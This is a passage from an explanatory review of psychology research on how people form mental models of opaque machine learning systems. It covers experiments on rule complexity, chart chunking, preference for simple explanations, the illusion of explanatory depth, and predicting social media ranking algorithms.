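Without names, rule 1 in the larger set would be "(windy or humming) and (weekend or laughing) and (sleepy or sneezing) → grains". This is longer, but the reader can check it from left to right without looking anything up. Both versions of the larger set contain 21 terms, counting the names, but the version with names takes up seven lines and the version without them takes up four.

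### What took the most time

Lage and colleagues measured how long people took to reach a correct answer and estimated how much each type of complexity added to that time. The last two columns of this table show their estimates multiplied by the range they tested.

| What increased | Range | Seconds per unit, clinical | Seconds per unit, recipe | Whole range, clinical | Whole range, recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
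| Chunks | 1 to 5 | 6.04 | 5.88 | 24.2 | 23.5 |
| Lines | 2 to 10 | 1.17 | 1.01 | 9.4 | 8.1 |
| Terms in each output | 2 to 5 | 2.35 | 1.57 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Repetitions of inputs | 2 to 5 | 1.90 | 0.88 | 5.7 | 2.7 |

People took about 24 seconds longer with five chunks than with one, but 8 or 9 seconds longer with ten lines than with two. Repeated terms had no significant effect, although the researchers had expected people to take longer to find the right rule when the same facts appeared in several lines. Other machine learning researchers had focused on reducing this overlap between rules. Lage and colleagues suggest paying more attention to length and to how a model introduces new concepts.

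People were slower when the chunks had names, by 13 seconds in the clinical version and 8 seconds in the recipe version, although the researchers had also expected names to help. Counterfactual questions took about 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions in all six experiments, and the difference was significant in five.

No type of complexity significantly changed how often people were right. Lage and colleagues think this is because they asked people to put accuracy first, so harder rules made people slower rather than less accurate. This is plausible, since accuracy was much lower in pilot studies where people had to hurry. An estate agent with a client waiting may not spend another 24 seconds checking a prediction, and the experiment can't show what mistakes she would make if she hurried.

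The researchers also made a mistake in reporting their results. They corrected for the number of tests, and with 66 tests in their tables, a result needed a *p*-value below about 0.0008 to count as significant. For the number of lines, the tables give 0.00001 in the clinical version and 0.003 in the recipe version, so only the clinical result was significant. But the text lists the recipe result as the only significant one. The longer technical report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), has the same mismatch, and the conference paper does not correct it.

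The same reversal occurs wherever the text singles out one version, including for the number of output terms and for counterfactual questions in the chunk experiment. Someone probably swapped the labels in either the text or the tables, so the 6.04 seconds could belong to the recipe version and the 5.88 to the clinical one. The ranking of the types of complexity is the same either way, but extra lines had a significant effect in only one version, and it is unclear which.

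### Are chunks really harder than lines?

The comparison between chunks and lines is less fair than it looks, because Lage and colleagues designed the questions so that people had to use every chunk, but not every line, to reach the answer. If the invented set had a fifth rule that began with "snowing", a reader could see at once that it didn't apply to this alien and skip the rest of it. With a fourth chunk, the reader would have to find another definition, compare it with the facts and remember the result.

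So perhaps people were slow because they had more steps to go through, and concepts are no harder than anything else that takes the same number of steps. An experiment could test this by adding chunks that don't affect the answer, or lines that people can't skip. Until someone runs one, the 6 seconds are best understood as the time added by a concept that the reader has to use.

Chunks also made the rule sets longer, because each named chunk added a line to define it and unnamed chunks lengthened the existing lines. The sets with named chunks had three more lines on average than those without names. At the rate from the size experiments, three lines would account for only 3 or 4 of the 8 to 13 extra seconds. But that rate is for lines that people can often skip, and they had to read the definitions.

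Lage and colleagues suggest two other reasons why names slowed people down: definitions may make the rules harder to scan, or people may prefer resolving one long line to resolving two short ones. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) proposes fluency, or how easily people process what they read, as an explanation. More than one of these explanations could be right, and the experiment can't show which.

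A simpler possibility is that these weren't yet chunks in Miller's sense. Those are familiar units that take a lot of learning to form, but a participant who read that "restless" meant "windy or humming" had only just met the idea. The researchers also told participants that every question was about a different alien, to discourage them from carrying anything over. They were like Smith's volunteers after a few minutes of study, who had names for groups of digits but still had to translate them.

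Names might help when the concepts are familiar. Lage and colleagues cite Schmid and colleagues (2016), who found that intermediate concepts people recognise can sometimes make a program faster to simulate. Lage and colleagues also recommend testing whether the disadvantage of names disappears when a concept is more familiar or used more often. An estate agent who reads "penthouse" in a rule probably won't need to look it up, though her definition may differ from the program's.

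The practice questions excluded more than half of the people recruited, so the results come from people who were already fairly good at this kind of logic. Others might find new concepts even harder, or find long lists just as hard.

The participants could also see the rules throughout, so they didn't have to remember the definitions, and the experiment didn't test Miller's limit or Cowan's. It didn't test how people form a mental model of a black box either, because they have to discover a black box's rules before they can use them. It does show that being able to see a model's rules isn't enough to make the model quick to simulate, even when there are only four.

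### Chunks in charts

Many explanations of machine learning models use charts instead of rules. In *COGAM* (2020), Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues tried to count the chunks in such charts, so that a designer could choose how much mental effort an explanation should take.

COGAM, short for Cognitive-GAM, combines two ways of explaining a prediction. A generalized additive model works out a separate effect for each input and adds the effects up. For flat prices, it might have one curve for floor area and another for building age, each showing how the price changes with that input. A sparse linear model uses only some of the inputs and multiplies each by a fixed number, which a chart can show as a bar. The curves are usually more accurate, but many of them are hard to take in at once. COGAM draws curves for some inputs and bars for others, and leaves out the least informative inputs.

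The researchers divided each curve into visual chunks at the points where it changes direction. A curve that rises and then falls has one turning point and therefore two chunks. They estimated the mental effort of the whole chart as proportional to

*C* + *αL* + *βB*

where *C* is the number of chunks in all the curves, *L* is the number of straight-line graphs and *B* is the number of bars. The weights *α* and *β* allow for straight lines and bars taking more or less effort than a section of curve.

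To find the weights, they timed 305 people as they studied and memorised charts about house prices. More graphs and more bars meant more reading time. But for a given number of curved graphs, more turning points went with slightly less reading time, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The number of curved graphs and the number of curve sections had risen together in the charts, so the researchers treated the first as a fixed fraction of the second. The weight for a section of curve became positive only under that assumption.

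After this step, a straight-line graph counted for about 1.8 sections of curve, and the paper's estimates imply that a bar counts for about 1.2. The paper gives *β* as 0.686, but this appears to be the weight of a bar relative to a straight-line graph. Even with people's age and recall taken into account, the statistical model explained only 34% of the variation in reading time (on a logarithmic scale). The formula is therefore a rough guide to how long a chart takes to study, and weak evidence that people think in sections of curve.

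Abdul and colleagues then tried many combinations of curves and bars on four datasets: two on house prices, one on concrete and one on wine. For two of them, they found charts that were about as accurate as the full set of curves and, by their formula, about as easy to read as the bars. For the third, more accurate charts had more chunks. For the fourth, on house prices in Ames, Iowa, the bars were already slightly more accurate than the curves. The accuracy lost by simplifying an explanation therefore depends on what the model has learned.

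In a final study with 398 people, each person saw a chart with only curves, only bars or a mixture. They memorised the chart and then reconstructed parts of it. Those who saw only bars or the mixture read faster and remembered more than those who saw only curves. One person said some inputs "didn't seem much different from random noise".

The ranking changed when people got their charts back and answered counterfactual questions about the price. People with all the curves were the most accurate, followed by those with the mixture and then those with bars. People could read the answer off a curve but had to multiply when using a bar. Some complained about this arithmetic. Norman saw similar trouble when people tried to run their models of calculators mentally.

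Having fewer chunks therefore helped people remember the explanation but didn't help them use it while it was in front of them. A designer might prefer the bars if the estate agent needs to remember roughly how the program works when she visits a client. If she can keep the chart open on her desk, she would learn more from the curves about what a second bathroom is worth.

### Learning a rule from examples

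Users of a black box see neither rules nor charts, so they have to work out the pattern from cases. Jacob Feldman, in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), asked why some concepts are easier to learn this way than others. *The logic of human learning* (Chater, 2000) describes his experiments, in which people saw pictures of "amoebas" that differed in features such as the size and shape of their nuclei, and had to learn which ones belonged to a particular species. Species with longer logical descriptions were harder to learn.

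A description here is a formula that joins features with "and", "or" and "not", and its length is the number of features it mentions. What counts is the shortest formula that picks out exactly the right objects. *Bridging Psychology and Mathematics* gives an example with eight objects, each of which is big or small, yellow or red, and a circle or a triangle. "All the circles" is a short description. "Small circles and yellow big objects" is longer, since the formula is

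(small and circle) or (big and yellow)

and mentions four features instead of one. Both groups contain four objects, so the difference isn't in how many things a person has to remember. For "all the circles", size and colour make no difference, but in the other group, colour matters only for big objects and shape only for small ones.

The same idea works outside such categories. *The language of geometry* reports that the length of the shortest description of a sequence of positions was an excellent predictor of how many mistakes educated adults made in remembering it. It also mentions research linking description length to how well people remembered sequences of digits. Chater called Feldman's result important but asked how far it would extend to other kinds of concepts. A program that returns prices is a different kind of concept from a species, which has members and non-members.

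Feldman's finding applies to black boxes more directly than the rules about aliens do, because people had to learn the pattern from cases. If a black box has a compact rule, its users should have a better chance of learning it. But the length of a rule depends on the vocabulary used to describe it. If the estate agent already has a word for a flat that is either small and central or large and new, a rule about such flats is short for her and long for the trainee. Similarly, a rule that is short in terms of the features a neural network computes may be very long in terms of features a person can see.

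More recent research on how people discover rules measures complexity without counting chunks. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) gave abstract puzzles to 40 people in one experiment and 220 in another. They generally succeeded but did worse when the rules were more complex. As they went on, they started their answers sooner but became slightly less accurate. People who got a puzzle wrong often took similar steps to the same wrong answer, which suggests that many had misunderstood the rule in the same way.

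## Why do mental models of black boxes come out too simple?

Mental models of black boxes probably come out too simple because a simple rule is easy to remember, feels like a good explanation, and works for most of the cases a person sees. People also tend to overrate how well they understand things, so they have little reason to look for what their rule leaves out. Most of the evidence for this account comes from general psychology. Experiments with machine learning systems support parts of it but don't test it as a whole.

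### Where the claim comes from

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) write in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* that people who deal with black boxes try to reduce the complexity, which may lead to "inaccurate or oversimplified mental models". They make this remark as background, with two citations, in a paper about how practitioners think about attacks on machine learning systems.

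*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur et al., 2020) studies how data scientists use interpretability tools, which are programs meant to help people understand a model. Someone with such a tool can see at least partly into the black box.

The other is to *Can Children Understand Machine Learning Concepts?* by Hitron, Orlev and colleagues (2019), which uses nearly the same phrase in its introduction and cites a paper from 2000 for it. In the 2000 research, children learned about breathing by designing artificial lungs. Black boxes in machine learning plausibly have the same effect as other black boxes, but the experiment by Hitron and colleagues tested something slightly different.

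### Children and a gesture recogniser

Hitron and colleagues gave 30 children aged 10 to 13 a stick containing a motion sensor, connected to a program that learns to recognise gestures. Building such a program takes four steps: labelling examples, picking out useful measurements from them, choosing a type of model, and evaluating the result on new examples. The researchers hid the two middle steps from all the children and varied which of the other two the children could do themselves.

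One group of ten trained and tested the program. They recorded and labelled gestures, made new ones to see whether the program recognised them, and added more examples when it didn't. A second group only recorded and labelled gestures, and never found out whether their training had worked. A third group only tested a program that the researchers had already trained.

The children who did both had to teach the program to recognise a stick that wasn't moving, then a circle, and then both a circle and a square. The program always assigned a movement to one of the categories it had, so if a child recorded only circles, it would label every movement a circle. The child had to work out that the program also needed examples of other movements.

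Before and after this activity, the researchers asked the children how two other systems worked. One recognised tennis strokes. The other was either a self-driving car that recognised obstacles or a smart speaker that recognised voices. The researchers noted whether each child mentioned that such a system needs many examples, varied examples, and negative examples, which show what it should not recognise. These are the results for the ten children who did both steps.

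| Idea mentioned | Tennis, before | Tennis, after | Car or speaker, before | Car or speaker, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many examples | 1 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Varied examples | 0 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Negative examples | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The other two groups didn't improve. Across both tests, the children who only labelled went from no mentions of these ideas to one, and those who only evaluated went from four to three.

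The children who only evaluated were the most like ordinary users of a black box, since they could see what the program did but not where its behaviour came from. Their results suggest that using a system teaches people little about how it was trained. This gap is in their structural mental models, though. Some of the children may have become good at predicting which gestures the program would recognise, but the researchers didn't ask them to do this.

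Many of the wrong explanations weren't especially simple. One child thought the stick used GPS to find its location, and another thought the car could detect DNA and photosynthesis. These mental models were inaccurate because they included capabilities the devices didn't have.

Seeing part of how a system worked improved the children's mental models but left them incomplete. The clearest simplifications came from the children who had seen the most. All ten explained that their own activity had needed many examples, varied examples and negative examples, but only three mentioned negative examples when they explained the tennis program. One child said that the researchers had probably done the same thing and "recorded many backhands", which is correct but leaves out variety and negative examples.

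The groups were small, and the children who did both steps also had more to do. Children who got stuck could receive a hint such as "The device knows only what you trained it to know", which gives away part of the answer. The difference between the groups was large enough to make the basic result believable, but the experiment can't show why a mental model ends up simple.

### Too much to keep in mind

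Suppose a lender's model approves applicants with high incomes, unless they have both high debt and a short credit history. It rejects everyone else. A broker who has sent it some applications believes that a high income means approval.

The broker's rule may be so simple because people can keep only a few chunks in mind at once. Lage and colleagues' study with alien rules and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment study suggest that people can also have too much to take in when they use a machine learning model.

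In both experiments, however, people could see the model. The broker can't, and has too little information about it rather than too much. The lender's rule also has only three inputs, so the broker could easily remember it after hearing it once.

Capacity may matter more while the broker is still trying to find the rule. If the application form has 30 fields and only three matter, the broker would have to remember many fields from many applications to find out which three. It is much easier to track one field and see whether it predicts the answer. Feldman's amoeba experiments fit this explanation, but they didn't involve machine learning systems, and nobody in them had to find three relevant features among 30.

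### A preference for fewer causes

People also prefer simple explanations, even when they could easily remember a longer one. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to explain why an alien had sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease always caused both symptoms, and two others caused one symptom each. When the students didn't know how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

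Choosing the single disease was sensible, because having two diseases is less likely than having one if all three are equally rare. So Lombrozo told another 144 students how common each disease was. In the most extreme version, 50 of the planet's 750 aliens had the disease that caused both symptoms, 610 had the second disease, and 620 had the third. If the two common diseases are independent, about 610 × 620 / 750 = 504 aliens have both, so having both is about ten times as likely as having the single disease. Over a third of the 18 students who saw this version still chose the single disease.

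Across all the versions, the students' choices roughly followed the formula

odds of choosing one disease = 4 × *P*(one disease) / *P*(two diseases)

where *P* is the probability of each explanation according to the numbers the students saw. If they had relied only on these numbers, the 4 would have been a 1. The students did take probability into account, but they started out treating the simpler explanation as about four times as likely as it was. The data are compatible with any factor from 2.3 to 6.

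In a third experiment, students learned how common the diseases were by watching individual aliens being tested, which is closer to how a broker learns about a lender. Those who chose the simple explanation when it was unlikely tended to overestimate how common its disease had been. A broker who has settled on income as the explanation could similarly misremember how often income decided the outcome. In the last experiment, students gave up the simple explanation when the complex one was clearly more probable.

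Pacer and Lombrozo later found, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, that people prefer explanations with fewer unexplained causes, rather than fewer causes overall. Suppose the broker thinks a client's recent move from abroad led to high debt and a short credit history, which in turn led to a rejection. This explanation has three causes, but only the move is unexplained, so by this measure it is as simple as an explanation with one cause.

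People also have a reason to accept complexity, which is that a complex explanation can fit the facts better. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, illustrate this with a plane crash. Either the landing system failed (*A*), or both the wings and the engine did (*B* and *C*). Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities in light of evidence, gives the odds after the crash as

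*P*(*A* | crash) / *P*(*B*, *C* | crash) = [*P*(*A*) / *P*(*B*, *C*)] × [*P*(crash | *A*) / *P*(crash | *B*, *C*)]

The first ratio on the right compares how likely the explanations were before the crash, and the second compares how likely each makes the crash. If each failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance and they are independent, the first ratio is 1,000. If both explanations make a crash certain, the second ratio is 1, and the simple explanation is 1,000 times as likely as the complex one. Now suppose black smoke came out of the engine before the crash. If *A* would produce both the smoke and the crash only once in 10,000 times, while *B* and *C* together always would, the odds become 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1, so the complex explanation is now ten times as likely as the simple one.

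Johnson and colleagues propose that people approximate this calculation with two rules of thumb: simple explanations are more likely to begin with, and complex ones fit the evidence better. In their experiments, people preferred simplicity more strongly when causes always produced their effects than when chance was involved, and more strongly for physical systems than social ones. A broker who thinks of the lender's model as a rule-following machine might therefore expect fewer causes than one who thinks of it as a kind of loan officer.

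The preference also depends on how the causes combine. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports an experiment with 544 adults that found a strong preference when either one cause or two could explain two separate effects, as with the alien's symptoms. The preference was only modest when the alternative to one cause was two causes that together produced a single effect, as when debt and credit history lead to a rejection. With another arrangement of causes, people preferred the complex explanation.

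Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions* covers seven experiments with 2,820 people. Participants preferred simple explanations when they had no statistics on how often each cause occurs or works. With those statistics, the preference often weakened or reversed. Users of a black box rarely get statistics on how often each input changes the outcome, so they are more like the participants without them.

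These findings come from general psychology, and their relevance to machine learning is a guess. Lombrozo's students chose from a list of explanations, while the broker has to think of one. Some evidence also points the other way. Johnson and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people chose curves to fit points on a chart, a task that resembles predicting a model's output. People tended to choose curves that were too complex, and believed that these passed closer to the points even when they didn't. An estate agent who works out how price depends on floor area may be more likely to see a pattern in random variation than to miss a real bend in the curve.

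### Exceptions that rarely turn up

Even someone with no preference for simplicity can end up with a simple rule if it keeps working. Suppose that 60% of the lender's applicants have high incomes, 30% have high debt and 20% have short credit histories, all independently of each other. The broker's rule and the lender's model disagree only about people with all three, and they make up

0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036

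or 3.6% of applicants. The chance that 20 applicants include none of these people is 0.964²⁰, or about 48%. Almost half of the brokers who start with this rule will therefore see it get 20 out of 20 right. A broker would need to see 82 applicants to have a 95% chance of coming across at least one exception.

One exception may not be enough for the broker to correct the rule. When the model rejects a client with a high income, high debt and a short history, the broker may conclude that high debt leads to rejection, or that a short history does. Either rule would explain the rejection, but both predict the model's decisions less well than the original rule. The last column shows what happens if the share of applicants with high debt rises to 60% and the share with short histories rises to 50%.

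| Broker's rule | Applicants it gets wrong | Share now | Share after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income means approval | High income, high debt, short history | 3.6% | 18% |
| High income means approval, unless debt is high | High income, high debt, long history | 14.4% | 18% |
| High income means approval, unless history is short | High income, low debt, short history | 8.4% | 12% |

The broker has probably already seen evidence against the second rule. About three in 20 applicants have a high income, high debt and a long history, and the model approves them all. But the broker had no reason to notice their debts while the income rule was working.

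Whether the original rule is too simple depends on what the broker uses it for. It is good enough for estimating how many clients will get a loan, but it is wrong every time for advising a client with a high income, high debt and a short history. It also becomes much less accurate after the change in the last column, which could happen if the lender started advertising to recent graduates. The model and the broker's rule would stay the same, but they would now disagree on 18% of applicants. The broker would probably notice soon, since only about 2% of groups of 20 applicants would contain no exception.

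The numbers hold only if the three characteristics are independent, which they may not be. If only one in ten people with high debt had a short history, the exceptions would fall to 1.8% of applicants, and 70% of brokers would see none in their first 20.

This calculation shows how a simple rule could survive, but it isn't evidence of what people do. An experiment would have to vary how often exceptions occur and then test people's predictions. The study in which children labelled gestures without evaluating them can't replace that experiment, because the children got no feedback. Even frequent exceptions might not correct a simple rule. In Glasgow and colleagues' baseball experiment, the classifier was often wrong and participants saw all of its answers, but those who saw only the pictures still predicted them badly.

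### Overrating one's own understanding

The illusion of explanatory depth, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated in 2002, often keeps people from noticing gaps in their mental models, so they don't try to fill them.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes research in which people rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, they gave lower scores. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

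The usual explanation is that people recognise how something works in general and mistake this for knowing the details. They may also mistake knowing how to use a thing (a functional mental model) for knowing how it works (a structural one). *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works and probably wants to know how to connect it to their phone, not how it uses radio waves. A broker who has just predicted 20 decisions correctly could easily make this second mistake.

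The illusion makes a simple mental model last longer, because a broker who feels sure of how the lender decides won't ask about credit history. It doesn't make the model simple in the first place.

Limited capacity could also make the illusion worse, if people need to think hard to notice what they don't know. Gaviria and Corredor tested this with 255 students, who rated their understanding of historical events. Some had to remember patterns of dots and syllables at the same time, under time pressure. This had no direct effect on the illusion. Students who did worse on the memory tasks showed a larger illusion, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and needs a new experiment to confirm it.

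Knowing more about a subject doesn't necessarily prevent the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor cite research by Fisher and Keil in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics. If the same is true of machine learning, data scientists could be more overconfident about the lender's model than the broker is. The original experiments on the illusion were about household objects and natural processes, but researchers have since tested for it in people who read explanations of AI predictions.

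### When simplifying is part of understanding

According to fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory of memory and decision-making, a simple mental model can be a sign of good understanding. Broniatowski (2021) applies the theory to machine learning in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

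In this theory, people store information in two ways at once. The verbatim version keeps the exact details, such as a 6% chance of rain. The gist keeps what those details mean to the person, such as "it basically won't rain". A gist can be a category, like some or none, or an order, like more or less. People prefer the least precise version that still lets them decide, and experts do this more in their own field than beginners do.

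Broniatowski gives an example in which one program for sorting online accounts into malicious and harmless is right 52.4% of the time and another 26.7%. A beginner would probably choose the first. If the two kinds of account are equally common, an expert would see that the first program is hardly better than tossing a coin, while the second would be right 73.3% of the time if its answers were reversed. The expert's gist, that the first has essentially no accuracy and the second has some, leaves out most of the numbers but leads to a better choice.

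He also distinguishes between explaining an output and interpreting it. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car detected an irregular flow of fuel. The interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic, and most drivers don't need to know more. Similarly, "high income means approval" may be all the broker needs to decide which clients to send to this lender.

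This is a good argument against treating every simple mental model as a failure, and it fits the distinction between simplified and oversimplified models. But the argument holds only if the mental model leaves out the right things. Broniatowski discusses a program that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they were treated very well. A doctor who knows that asthma lowers the predicted risk has an accurate functional mental model of the program. But a doctor who doesn't know the reason might send these patients home, even though they are in more danger without that care.

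Experts can safely leave out details because they know their subject well enough to tell which ones matter. The broker, by contrast, leaves out credit history because they have never found out that it matters. Someone who knew the lender's whole rule might use the same shortcut for most clients, but would know when to stop using it. Most of the research behind fuzzy-trace theory is about how people understand texts, numbers and risks, so it doesn't show whether users of a black box can get a good gist from its outputs alone.

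People can also manage with simple mental models because they rely on others for the details. *Folkscience* (Keil, 2003) describes how people get by with a rough framework and an ability to judge whose knowledge to rely on. A driver can know little about engines because mechanics know more. This works less well for a large neural network if even the people who built it can't explain a particular prediction.

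In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) notes that scientists' explanations are always incomplete, so he questions whether this alone means they have an illusion of understanding. He recommends treating explanations as provisional and using methods that can show where they fail.

The broker could do something similar by sending made-up applications to the lender's model, if the lender allowed it. With three yes-or-no inputs, there are only 2³ = 8 possible applications, and trying them all would reveal the whole rule. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are 1,048,576, so the broker would have to choose which to try. The broker would be unlikely to choose the right ones without already suspecting that debt and credit history matter together.

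## Can people predict a system whose workings they cannot follow?

People can predict a system they can't follow if it does a familiar task in much the way they would. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) asked 1,250 people to predict how an algorithm would rank social media posts. Participants did well when a large language model ranked the posts by how well written they were, and much worse when a simple program ranked them by their use of commas.

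Both algorithms were black boxes to the participants, who saw only the posts and their order. The language model was far more complicated than the comma program, so something other than the amount of computation must have made the difference.

### Complex computation, simple behaviour

A neural network that labels pictures as cats or dogs may do billions of calculations for each picture. Nobody could follow them all, but anyone who knows the two animals can predict the label, because the network's behaviour is simple even though its computation is complex. The lender's model in the previous section is closer to the opposite, since a computer could run it with three comparisons, but a broker could watch 20 of its decisions and still believe the wrong rule.

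Computational complexity depends only on the system, and a programmer could measure it by counting parameters or steps. Behavioural complexity also depends on the observer. It is roughly the length of the shortest description of what the system does, using concepts the observer already has. This is close to the description length that Feldman used to explain why some species of amoeba are harder to learn than others. "Tells cats from dogs" is a very short description, however large the network is. Popowski and colleagues make a similar point about gravity, whose effects people predict every day without understanding general relativity.

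### Available, compact and aligned

To predict an algorithm, a person has to notice what it responds to, combine what they noticed into a mental model, and apply that model to new cases. Popowski and colleagues derive one condition from each of these steps. An algorithm is *available* if the idea behind it comes readily to mind when a person sees what it does. It is *compact* if the idea forms a single unit, or chunk. It is *aligned* if it applies the idea as the person would. (In most writing about AI, alignment means that a system's goals match human values, but here it only means agreement about a concept.)

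According to the theory, people predict an algorithm accurately if and only if it meets all three conditions. A huge neural network can therefore be predictable, and even a trivial program is unpredictable if it fails any one of them.

Popowski and colleagues illustrate each kind of failure with an image classifier:

- A classifier that separates American crows from common ravens isn't available to most people, because the distinction would never occur to them.
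- A classifier that flags ten dog breeds with nothing in common isn't compact. Even an expert on dogs would struggle to work out the whole list.
- A classifier that separates cats from dogs but often gets them wrong isn't aligned. People will have the right idea and still make wrong predictions.

Whether an algorithm meets a condition depends partly on the person using it. An ornithologist, for example, might spot the crows at once. Popowski and colleagues therefore say that an algorithm meets a condition when it does so for the largest share of the people concerned.

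### Twenty-five ways to rank a feed

To test the theory, the researchers built 25 ranking algorithms that covered every combination of conditions and assigned about 50 people in the United States to each algorithm.

| Conditions | Algorithms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all three | 5 | Most likes first; newest first; best written first, as rated by GPT-4o |
| Fails only availability | 4 | Most first-person pronouns; most commas as a share of punctuation |
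| Fails only compactness | 4 | Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views |
| Fails only alignment | 4 | Most likes first, with some posts randomly swapped |
| Fails two or three | 8 | Relevance to winter, from a vague prompt; a mixture of pronouns, word length and punctuation |

Each participant studied a feed of political posts from Twitter/X for at least a minute. They could see each post's text, date, and number of likes, replies, retweets and views. Half the posts came from the top eighth of the algorithm's ranking and half from the bottom eighth. The researchers told participants nothing about how the algorithm worked.

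Participants then practiced on ten pairs of new posts. For each pair, they predicted which post the algorithm would rank higher and learned whether they were right. They then did 30 more pairs without feedback. They earned five dollars, plus ten cents for every correct answer beyond the 15 they could expect from guessing.

People were right 85% of the time when the algorithm met all three conditions and 54% of the time when it didn't. Random guessing would have given 50%. People's accuracy was 79.6% on the least predictable of the five algorithms that met all the conditions, and 61.6% on the most predictable of the other 20.

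The writing-quality ranking was among the five, although it came from GPT-4o, which has a vast number of parameters. Predictions of the comma ranking stayed within ten percentage points of guessing. Anyone could have checked that ranking by counting punctuation marks, but few people think about commas when they read a political post.

### Good predictions from wrong accounts

Afterwards, participants described in their own words how they thought the algorithm worked. Two researchers scored each description from 0 (no real match with the algorithm) to 3 (a complete match). Only 133 people, or 11%, scored 2 or 3. People who had found the right idea rarely had trouble applying it. Those with a complete match had predicted 97.5% of the pairs correctly, and those who scored 2 had predicted 90%. People whose descriptions were completely wrong averaged 55%.

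The paper reports that 125 people, or 61% of those whose algorithm met all three conditions, gave a description scoring 2 or 3, but these two figures are inconsistent. Half is the safer figure, because five algorithms with about 50 people each make about 250 people. For 125 to be 61%, the five groups would have needed only about 205 people in total.

If half of these people had the right idea and scored between 90% and 97.5%, the other half must have averaged between about 73% and 80% for the whole group to average 85%. So people who couldn't say what the algorithm did made many of the accurate predictions. Across the whole experiment, about 100 people (8% of participants) got at least 80% of the pairs right with a description that matched the algorithm weakly or not at all.

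They could do this because other features of the posts correlated with the one the algorithm used. Popowski and colleagues checked how often two different rankings put the same pair of posts in the same order.

| Algorithm | Alternative ranking | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Most likes | Replies, retweets or views | 100% |
| Writing quality | Least toxic first | 85% |
| Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | Retweets | 82% |
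| Factual presentation | Least toxic first | 77% |
| Newest first | Right-wing posts first | 72% |

Someone who thought that the first algorithm counted retweets could therefore get every pair right. The second row makes the success with GPT-4o harder to interpret. Someone who put the less abusive post on top would have scored 85% without using GPT-4o's criteria for good writing, and unusually few descriptions of this algorithm matched completely.

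Some shortcuts relied on features the algorithm did not use. One participant put the post with fewer words on top and got 87% right, though her algorithm used the formula with likes, retweets and views. Two people whose algorithm counted first-person pronouns got near-perfect scores by ranking lower any post that was 15, 16 or 17 days old.

Most people with the formula that used likes, retweets and views found no such shortcut, although retweets alone would have been a good guide. The formula subtracts retweets, so the shortcut was presumably to rank the less shared post higher, which is the opposite of what people expect from a feed.

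A mental model like this, such as the estate agent's belief that her program favours bright rooms, works only while the features a person relies on stay correlated with the ones the system uses. In an earlier study by Popowski and colleagues, people predicted a ranking by likes divided by views better than the theory allowed, apparently by using features correlated with that ratio. When the researchers chose posts for which those shortcuts no longer worked, people's accuracy fell.

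The wrong descriptions weren't all too simple. Nearly half named a single feature, but many were wrong because people had added features the algorithm didn't use. When the ranking didn't depend on likes, views or other signs of engagement, 44% of participants still thought it did. More than 50 people said they had started with a simpler idea and added to it after getting practice questions wrong. They often ended up with a list of features, such as views, retweets, date and whether the post mentioned Trump, without saying how the features combined. Such a list is hard to disprove, because some mixture of its items will fit almost any result. It is also hard to use, and among people whose descriptions were completely wrong, those who listed more features did about as well as those who listed fewer.

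### Does the experiment support the theory?

Part of the theory is true almost by definition. If a person knows the idea behind an algorithm, applies it without mistakes, and agrees with the algorithm on 90% of pairs, they will predict 90% of the pairs correctly, because agreeing with the algorithm and predicting it are the same thing here. Popowski and colleagues suggest measuring alignment by comparing an algorithm's output with people's own judgements. An experiment can then only test whether people find the idea, and the answer already follows in part from the definitions of availability and compactness.

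The "only if" half is more informative, because people could have learned the comma rule during ten practice questions and mostly didn't. Random swaps in a ranking limited how well anyone could score, but they also led some people to give up the right idea, an effect that the definition of alignment doesn't include. One participant, whose algorithm ranked factual posts first with some swaps, considered news against opinion and then dropped it, saying "but then I had no idea".

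Popowski and colleagues decided for themselves which conditions each algorithm met, and some of their decisions are easy to dispute. They counted a post's focus on achievement as available, because people often discuss how social media rewards users for sharing their successes, but they counted a post's focus on time as unavailable. The algorithm that ranked posts by their focus on time was one of the two most predictable algorithms that failed a condition. The decisions would be more convincing if independent judges who didn't know the theory had made them.

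The choice of algorithms matters too. The earlier study used 12, and its results mostly supported the theory. The exception was the ranking by likes divided by views, which the researchers had labelled as not compact. They left it out of the new experiment, along with two others, because it was too similar to simpler rankings and because they weren't sure that two features were enough to make an algorithm non-compact. They report this openly and their reasons are sensible, but all five algorithms that met every condition in the new experiment came from the earlier study, where people had already predicted them well as a group. All the added algorithms failed at least one condition. The new experiment is therefore a better test of whether the conditions are necessary than of whether they are sufficient.

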